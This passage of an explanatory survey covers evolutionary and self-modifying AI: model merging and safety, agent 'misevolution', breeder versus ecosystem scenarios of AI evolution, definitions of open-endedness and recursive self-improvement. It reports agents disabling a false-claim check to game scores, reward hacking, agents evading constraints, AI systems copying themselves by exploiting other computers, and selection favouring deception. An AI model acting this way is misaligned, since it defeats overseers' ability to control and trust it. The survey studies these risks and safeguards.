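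Dilution can also remove harmful behaviour. When Zhou and Rodolà merged a model that gave harmful answers with a harmless one in equal parts, only about 1% of the harmful behaviour remained. In both experiments, merging weakened a trait that only one parent had gained from extra training, which was caution in one case and harmfulness in the other. A merge with one harmful parent is therefore not always harmful, but nobody can tell from the merging recipe alone which trait will survive.

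Merging can preserve safety when the search measures it. Hammoud and colleagues generated examples of safe answers and added them to the data that guides the merge, so that it was optimised for safety as well as for other skills. They report merged models that did well on both safety and their specialist subjects. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* also describes SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers to protect safety training. According to the survey, subtracting a model's biases aggressively often makes its writing less fluent and its answers worse, while a cautious merge may leave them in place.

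*AlignMerge* (2025) instead limits how much a merge may reduce a measure of alignment, the model's agreement with its intended safe behaviour. On harmful and ambiguous requests, ordinary merging had a few failures in which the answers moved away from those of the safety-trained parent but weren't toxic enough for a classifier to block. The AlignMerge models stayed close to that parent without copying its worst fault, which was refusing to discuss whole subjects such as protests. This evidence comes from the method's developers, and one of their measures of success is the quantity the method protects, so an independent safety test would be more convincing.

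### Agents that change while in use

Safety can also weaken in agents that keep modifying themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls this "misevolution" and traces it to changes in the agent's model weights, memory of past tasks, tools and workflow. The resulting problems included weaker safety behaviour, reward hacking after deployment, and insecure tools that agents wrote and then reused. They occurred even in agents built on leading models. Preventive instructions in the prompt helped somewhat, but the paper describes them as far from a full solution.

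An agent's memory can select for unintended traits even when nobody runs an evolutionary search. Suppose a customer-service agent stores a note about each conversation along with the customer's rating, and consults the highest-rated notes when it handles a new case. If customers who receive refunds give high ratings, notes about refunds will come up most often. The agent then gives more refunds, including some that company policy forbids, and stores more notes about them. The notes vary, persist and get reused according to their ratings. These conditions are enough for selection, so the agent can come to put ratings ahead of policy without the company deciding that it should.

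Wang and colleagues' results make this more plausible. All 16 of their evolved agents lost skills even though the search rewarded solving tasks, and caution has even less protection when no score measures it.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to a newer system, Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. The run can also include updates to the model itself. This makes safety testing harder, because the agent may have changed itself since passing the test.

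### Breeders and ecosystems

So far, people have chosen what the search rewards, sometimes badly. *Evolvable AI* (2026), a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, also considers what would happen if nobody chose. In its breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with livestock. In its ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and a system's fitness is how well it spreads, so the systems that spread best become the most common.

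The paper's case against the ecosystem scenario rests partly on digital evolution experiments such as Tierra, a virtual world that Thomas Ray built more than 30 years ago, in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selection pressure was for fast copying. Programs became shorter, which made them faster to copy, and some became parasites that ran the copying code of other programs. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that the hosts then evolved resistance, new parasites exploited the old ones, and cheats invaded groups of cooperating programs. All these programs were tiny and had no intelligence, so Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI could become dangerous by evolving well before it matches human ability.

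HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* describes the breeder scenario as less likely to end in catastrophe, but not safe. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might also help a system deceive or evade people, so this selection could favour dangerous traits as well as useful ones. Farm animals pose less of this risk because farmers have selected them for traits such as milk yield, which don't help them escape control.

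The paper recommends intervening at each stage of the evolutionary loop. To control copying, people would have to approve any step by which a system deploys or hosts itself. To control inheritance, developers would review adapters and merges and track their lineage. They would also test routinely for deception, so that selection disfavours deceptive variants. The paper also calls for licensing, staged releases and audits.

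*Robot Evolution* proposes that evolving robots should reproduce only in a central facility, which could limit their number, test each new robot before release and stop the process with a kill switch. Software is harder to confine this way because copying it requires only a computer with enough capacity.

### How close the ecosystem scenario is

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous but doesn't think it has begun. His main objection is that people still control reproduction. He says systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, but people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring, and none of the agents reproduces in the wild. Boudry is right about this system, because its agents had no way to copy themselves outside the experiment.

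Müller and colleagues had argued that control is already divided among many parties. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, and a platform may select for engagement even if the original developer selected for obedience. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, even if the breeders have different aims. People bred dogs without any central plan, and the results varied widely instead of converging on one selfish type. If someone breeds an AI system for fraud, the harm comes from that person's intentions. This distinction matters for policy, because laws can deter a fraudster but not a self-spreading program. Boudry accepts that breeding by bad actors can still cause serious social harm, and the distinction matters less to the victims.

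Boudry also disagrees with Müller and colleagues about whether greater ability weakens control. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. However, a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and uses the internet has many more ways to act. The analogy shows that ability doesn't always bring a drive to escape, but it is weak evidence about systems that have the means to do so. Müller and colleagues argue plausibly that control declines as ability rises, but they don't measure this decline.

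In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that the threat may be near. One reports that AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, and the other that AI systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These findings are more relevant than benchmark gains because an ecosystem can't start without copying. But people ran both experiments, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying did not result from evolution. For an ecosystem to form, copies would also have to obtain computing power for long periods, vary in ways their descendants inherit, and survive people's attempts to remove them.

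If AI systems began copying themselves outside human control, trying to remove them could make the problem worse. Any method that misses some copies favours those best at avoiding it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research therefore says that human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Boudry accepts the argument about resistance but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never produced a true catastrophe. Neither analogy establishes what capable AI systems would do. The argument about resistance applies only once systems are spreading, so imperfect measures are still useful before then if they make a first escape less likely.

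The two sides hold similar views on policy. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying action when the possible harm is severe. Boudry supports their measures against self-replicating AI and thinks such agents should probably be banned, although he considers the danger much less immediate.

Rana and Singh propose checking a system for five properties: creating new copies without human help, passing changes on, producing variation, facing selection, and having access to an environment such as the web or cloud computers. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has three of these, since its agents inherit code, modify it and compete on benchmarks. But a fixed program decides when to create a new agent, and the agents run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with strict limits on web access. The test therefore distinguishes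 the Darwin Gödel Machine from an ecosystem more precisely than the word "evolutionary" does. As conditions for releasing a system, Rana and Singh also propose banning autonomous acquisition of cloud resources and unsupervised self-deployment, and requiring signed agent variants that can be revoked, sandboxed execution, independent logs of high-risk tool calls, and shutdown tests. They don't specify how much of each property would be too much.

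### What each safeguard catches and misses

Hidden tests catch candidates that exploit a quirk of the visible ones. In the example of 1,000 programs, suppose a hidden test also wrongly passes 2% of bad programs, but for unrelated reasons. Only 0.04% of the 900 bad programs, or fewer than one, would then pass both. If both tests have the same flaw, the hidden one adds nothing. It also loses its value if developers repeatedly use it to choose parents, because it then becomes part of the fitness function.

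No practical number of tests reliably catches very rare failures. Müller and colleagues stress that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, as a breeder judges an animal. If a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing it, but a million uses would produce about 100 failures.

A safety score in the fitness function helps selection preserve caution, but only the kinds of caution that the score measures. Candidates can also game the score, as some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did when they disabled the check for false claims. A test that counts only refusals would reward a model that refuses everything, so the test needs to include harmless requests as well. If safety and ability scores are added, a candidate can offset a 5-point loss in safety with a 6-point gain in ability. A minimum safety score prevents this. The minimum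 should apply before a candidate enters the archive, because a quality-diversity search might otherwise keep an unsafe candidate as the best of its kind and use it as a parent.

Records of descent help people trace where a fault began and which other candidates inherited it. Sakana AI credits such records with exposing the disabled check. Rana and Singh want developers to keep them for prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges and reward models. But people have to read the records, which is easier for 80 coding agents than for thousands of candidates. The records are also more informative for code than for weights, because the purpose of a changed line of code may be clear from reading it, while a merge record lists the parents and mixing ratios without showing how the model's behaviour changed.

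Human approval of the survivors can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a program that passes every test in an obviously absurd way. It works less well when there are many survivors or the fault is hard to see. By the fifth generation of the example, reviewers would face 726 programs, 368 of them bad. If they spotted 90% of the bad ones and approved every good one, 37 bad programs would remain, about 9% of those approved. If the approved programs then became parents, the reviewers' judgement would be part of the fitness function, and the search would favour faults that reviewers often overlook.

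## Which decisions people still make, and what open-ended search would require

In the example with four prompts, a person decided everything except which wordings survived. Later systems use a language model to make some of these decisions. The table shows who or what makes each decision in the four kinds of search.

| Decision | Prompt evolution | Merging | Architecture search | Self-modifying agents |
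|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People | People | People | People |
| Search space | People choose which prompts may change | People choose the parent models and the merging method | People list the options, or a language model writes them (ASI-Arch, AgentNAS) | People lock some parts, such as the scoring; the rest of the agent's code is open |
| Mutation method | A language model follows people's instructions; Promptbreeder also evolves some of these | A fixed algorithm | A fixed algorithm or a language model | The agent edits its own code; Hyperagents can also rewrite the part that makes the edits |
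| Tests | People | People; in AC/DC, a language model writes new tasks | People; ASI-Arch adds a language model's rating | People |
| Stopping point | People | People | People | People |
| Do products feed back into the search? | Prompts become parents, but the model that edits them stays the same | Merged models become parents in CycleQD and M2N2 | Designs become parents but don't run the search | Yes, new agents make the next changes |

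People set the goal and the stopping point in every column, and they supply nearly all the tests. They have given up more control over mutation than over any other step. Self-modifying agents come closest to a closed loop because the agent being improved also carries out the search, whereas a better architecture doesn't help the search propose the next one.

Such a search still has a goal when the score is removed. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes agents that improve themselves without a reward but still work towards a written goal. With a GPT model, the goal was to produce an agent that was better at improving agents, including itself. With a DeepSeek model, the goal put more weight on solving tasks in general, and the researchers added design advice, such as keeping planning in proportion to the task.

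### A definition of open-ended search

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be prompts, agents, Go strategies or scientific papers. The observer has seen the first t artifacts and tries to predict a later artifact, T. The expected prediction error is E[ℓ(t, T)]. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

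- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more artifacts always improves the prediction. Suppose the prediction error equals T − t, the number of steps from the last artifact seen (t) to the one being predicted (T). An observer who has seen 10 artifacts has an error of 20 on the 30th and 30 on the 40th, so the system meets the novelty condition. After the observer has seen 20 artifacts, the error on the 40th falls from 30 to 20, so the system also meets the learnability condition.

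A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static, and from then on every future frame is equally hard to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, it fails the learnability condition. Each new channel may be a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help to predict it.

A search that has converged also fails on novelty. Once the population contains only rewordings of prompt F, an observer can predict the next candidate fairly well, and later candidates will be no harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues argue similarly that if a language model is trained on a fixed dataset, an observer who could model that dataset would eventually find nothing new in the model's output.

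No experiment can confirm a condition about every future artifact, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its abilities kept surprising human observers for about a month of training and then began to level off. The formal conditions set no minimum size for the increase in difficulty. A system could satisfy them with surprises that shrink towards zero, so a useful test would also have to measure how large the surprises are.

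### Objections to relying on an observer

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, kept finding strategies that expert players found surprising and could learn from. An observer who already knew perfect play would find none of them new, and an average player would eventually stop learning from them. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition but notes that it is subjective in this way.

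Hughes and colleagues reply that the claim becomes measurable with a fixed observer, such as a group of people or a particular prediction program. Researchers could then test how well that observer forecasts the next artifacts. The observer also has to choose the error measure before seeing the system, which makes it harder to declare a favoured system open-ended afterwards.

They also suggest that all reasonable observers might agree in the long run if their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. But such an observer would eventually predict almost perfectly any system that runs a fixed, deterministic program, so reasonable observers might agree mainly that very little is open-ended.

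*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a vision-language model as the observer. The model turns each image from a simulated world into a list of numbers, and the program compares these numbers with those of the most similar earlier image. The search looks for worlds whose images differ as much as possible from their own earlier images. The resulting score is usable, but it measures only novelty and depends on which visual features the chosen model captures.

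*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) summarises a more basic objection from Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, who argue that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined in advance. For example, if an observer predicts only the scores of AI agents and the agents begin to differ in how they cooperate, the measure will miss the most important novelty. Hughes and colleagues disagree and consider measurement both possible and important. A fixed measure can still show that a search has stalled, but only in the respects it covers, so the objection weakens negative results more than positive ones.

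Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without getting better at anything. They propose a definition based on useful information. An agent repeatedly chooses an action A and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts θ about its environment. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that the agent needs, on average, to earn that reward:

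B(ρ) = smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A with an expected reward of at least ρ

The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how closely the choice of action depends on the unknown facts. The environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its rewards, averaged over time, grow in proportion to time.

By this definition, choosing from a fixed list is never open-ended, because picking one of n items takes at most log₂ n bits. For the 46,656 architectures in the earlier six-layer example, the limit is 15.5 bits, however long the search runs. An endless list isn't enough by itself. Zhu and Van Roy prove that if the options are unrelated, the average grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

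Their example of an open-ended environment amounts to an infinite row of switches, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed, unknown amount of reward. Only about 16% of the switches help, so turning them on at random loses reward, but there is always another useful switch to find.

This definition rules out endless novelty that brings no improvement. But it requires a reward, so someone must already have decided what counts as better. It suits a search with a fixed goal and unlimited ways to pursue it, while Hughes and colleagues' definition also covers a search whose goals change.

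### Why a fixed goal can block discovery

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued in 2015 that an ambitious goal can be a poor guide to reaching it. As Hughes and colleagues summarise the argument, the stepping stones to a solution often don't resemble the solution, so a search that keeps only the candidates that look closest to the goal discards them.

Suppose a robot has to find the exit of a maze, and its fitness is higher the closer it finishes to the exit in a straight line. The exit is just behind a wall, and the only way round starts by leading away from the exit. Selection will fill the population with robots that drive up to the wall, and will remove those that set off on the right path. Stanley and Lehman's alternative, novelty search, rewards a robot for ending up somewhere that earlier robots did not. Once the area in front of the wall is full, only robots that go elsewhere score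 well, and some of these will eventually reach the exit.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some support to this argument, since two ancestors of its best agent scored below their parents. But novelty is a weak guide in a large search space, where most new things are useless. In the tests with 15 language models, the novelty of a model's candidates didn't predict its final result. A fixed goal also works well when every small step is valuable in itself, as when AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel in Gemini's training code. Stanley and Lehman's argument is strongest for distant goals whose intermediate steps nobody can recognise. The argument also depends on some sense of which novelties are interesting, which people have found very hard to write down as a formula.

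### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed applying this kind of search to the whole of AI. He contrasted it with what he called the manual approach, in which researchers discover the components of intelligence one at a time and then work out how to combine them. His partial list of candidate components has dozens of entries, from layer types to exploration methods. Combining even a dozen is hard, because a component that works well with some may fail with others.

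An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn as much as possible automatically. Clune says it needs three pillars: learning architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which agents learn. He considers generating environments the hardest and least studied of the three.

He offers three main reasons to expect such an algorithm to work. Learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, most clearly in computer vision after 2012. The approach can also use more computing power as it becomes available. Finally, Darwinian evolution is a simple algorithm that has already produced general intelligence.

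The argument from evolution shows that the approach is possible but gives little indication of how much computation it would need, and Clune acknowledges that natural evolution used an unfathomable amount. He also cites records that architecture search had set in image classification, but that evidence now looks weaker. AmoebaNet's record owed more to its size than to evolution, and random search later performed nearly as well as several leading methods. Clune thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

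An AI-generating algorithm need not be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues note that if its goal were to pass a Turing test, it could stop producing anything new once it had passed.

The systems covered so far work mainly on the first two pillars. ASI-Arch designs architectures, for example, and ASI-Evolve also writes learning algorithms. People still provide the tasks for most of these systems.

### Systems that create their own tasks

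POET was an early attempt at the third pillar. It evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that control a simulated two-legged walker. Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019) introduced it with Kenneth Stanley in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, and *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes the algorithm.

1. Start with one course and one agent.
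2. From time to time, find the courses whose agents score above a set minimum, choose some at random, and mutate them into new courses.
3. Train each agent on its own course.
4. Test every agent on every course. If another agent does better than a course's own, replace the course's agent with a copy of the better one.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 allows skills from one course to help on another. For instance, an agent that has learned to step over stumps might be the best starting point for a course with gaps. Wang and colleagues report that POET solved many courses that an agent could not learn by training on them directly, even when a control method led it there through a series of increasingly difficult courses. This result supports the idea of stepping stones, though only in one simple simulated world.

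People still chose the kinds of obstacle POET could use and the numbers that describe them, which limited what it could invent. Hughes and colleagues point out that POET's progress must level off once its agents can solve every terrain those numbers can express. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges the limits of the original setting and adds that POET's potential was harder to establish without a general measure of open-ended progress.

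A richer world contains endless tasks that an agent could learn but nobody would care about, such as walking slightly different distances. *OMNI* (2023) uses a large model trained on human data to judge which learnable tasks are also interesting. Agents trained this way did better than agents that practised random tasks or the tasks on which they were improving fastest. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses a model to write the environments as code, so the search can go beyond a fixed list of obstacles. Its judgement of what is interesting still comes from people, but through the model's training text instead of a formula.

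Other systems create new challenges by making agents compete or cooperate. *ROTATE* (2025) trains an agent to work with unfamiliar teammates, and its developers argue it meets Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. In Digital Red Queen, a 2026 project by Sakana AI and MIT, language models write programs that fight each other in Core War, a game set inside a simulated computer. Each improvement makes the contest harder for the other programs, so people don't have to write new tests, though they still set the rules.

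Researchers now also test the skill of writing good tasks separately. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent receives an existing task and a record of another model attempting it. The agent must then write a new task, but the benchmark specifies which behaviours the task should bring out in that model. The agent's score is the product of three terms: whether the task is valid, how well its difficulty suits the model, and how many of the specified behaviours it brings out. The difficulty term favours tasks the model solves only sometimes. A task that scores 1 for validity, 0.8 for difficulty and 0.5 for behaviours gets 0.4 overall, and an invalid task gets zero.

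Commercial AI training still depends heavily on human experts to create its tasks. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that hires specialists, such as private-equity professionals, to design realistic working environments and the criteria for success. Frontier developers buy these environments by the thousand, and AI agents increasingly help produce them.

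*RSI-Env* (2026) leaves even more decisions to the agent. In its most general task, the agent must improve itself without losing existing abilities, and it may retrain its model, change its harness or both. People set this aim, but the agent chooses what to improve and what evidence of progress to collect. A separate controller decides whether to accept the new version. The agent's instructions include a warning that the automatic checks establish only that the new version runs, not that it is more capable.

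### Plans to automate the whole loop

Several of these researchers now work at Recursive Superintelligence, whose co-founders include Jeff Clune and Hughes's co-author Tim Rocktäschel. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that investors valued the company at $4.65 billion. The company says the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that recursively improves itself through open-ended algorithms, and it plans to automate AI research before other sciences.

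GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* says the company's system is meant to identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. GV is one of the company's main investors and would profit from its success. In NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, the chief executive, Richard Socher, says that one AI improving another isn't yet recursive self-improvement, which requires the whole process of having ideas, carrying them out and validating them to run automatically. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls short of this standard because people chose the benchmarks used to validate its agents.

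Sakana AI has set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo with a four-phase plan. The company wants to build models designed for agents, use them to automate research, have agents write and verify the code of their own underlying models, and finally make the results available to countries and institutions with modest computing resources. It argues that self-improvement can work with few samples, and cites ShinkaEvolve, which needed only 150 samples on some optimisation problems.

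That example is less persuasive now that simple baselines have matched ShinkaEvolve on most of the problems tested. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself* calls the plan a strategic bet, with no proof yet that self-improvement can make up for the advantage of very large data centres. Sakana AI reports seeing self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in use, and agents that find ways around their constraints. It treats these faults as the central engineering problem.

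Xu Weixian, one of the researchers behind ASI-Evolve, describes a much larger role for people. In an interview quoted in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, he says that "the initial experimental purpose and core ideas are always proposed by humans". He values the system for quickly exploring a direction people have chosen, and expects researchers to spend more time defining problems. The ASI-Arch results fit this view, since about half of the ideas in its designs came from a collection of human papers.

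Xu describes a system that exists, while Recursive and Sakana AI describe ones they hope to build, so both accounts could be correct. They differ on whether human direction is a bottleneck or a large part of what makes the search work. A useful experiment would be to run the same system with goals written by people and with goals it wrote itself, on equal budgets, and have outside experts judge the discoveries without knowing which goals led to them.

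### How strongly AI research feeds back into itself

AI could speed up its own development without becoming open-ended, for example by improving ever faster on one fixed benchmark. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong this feedback loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power from outside it.

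Their model follows a cycle. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × 6.5 > 1

The figure of 6.5 means that a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at roughly 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both tripled each year. Each index point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At 15%, a rise of 0.065 points makes research about 1% more productive, which is just enough to produce the next 1% improvement in algorithmic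 efficiency.

They estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came with those 16 points, each point added about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to another of only about 0.6%, then 0.35%, and the improvements shrink towards zero.

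This calculation is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect is growing. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, each point would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but they don't rule out that it could be soon. A shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back, and so could progress that speeds up only on narrow, easily checked tasks.

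In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that the model is not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. It also places the model below its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress caused by AI. This agrees with the calculation, but Anthropic is judging its own model.

Later evidence suggests stronger feedback. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before its planned stock-market listing, and redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence. The estimate makes the July assessment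 look less reliable as a guide to the present, but even a correct estimate wouldn't establish that the acceleration would continue without growing outside resources.

### Oversight when the search sets its own tests or goals

If a search writes its own tests, a rising score is no longer good evidence of progress. Suppose an agent solves 60 of its 100 test tasks, and the search replaces 30 of the other 40 with easier ones that the agent can solve. The score rises to 90% although the agent hasn't changed. This could happen just because the search is more likely to keep tasks that produce higher scores.

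People can detect this fault as long as they still set the goal. They can keep the original 100 tasks outside the search and rerun them, which would show that the agent still solves 60. They can also check a sample of the new tasks against the goal, as AutoDataBench's judge does when it looks at whether a task brought out the intended behaviour.

Oversight is harder when the goal comes from the search, because there is no agreed purpose to check the tests against. If an agent decides to work on speed instead of accuracy, nobody can call that a failure without bringing in a goal of their own. People would have to rely more on limits that apply whatever the goal is, such as restricting what the system can access and requiring approval before anyone uses its products. Hughes and colleagues say that directing such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended is an open problem, since it may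 have no clear objective to adjust and is unpredictable by design. They suggest that it should at least alert people to unexpected and possibly important results.

Reviewers could also test the learnability condition by studying earlier generations of agents and predicting, before each new generation is tested, how it will behave and where it will fail. If the predictions stop improving as the reviewers see more agents, the search is no longer open-ended for them, and they are also losing the understanding they need to supervise it. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a system whose products people can't understand may be unsafe as well as no longer learnable. A developer could set a limit on the reviewers' errors in advance and pause the search when the errors exceed it, so that people would still decide at least when the search stops.
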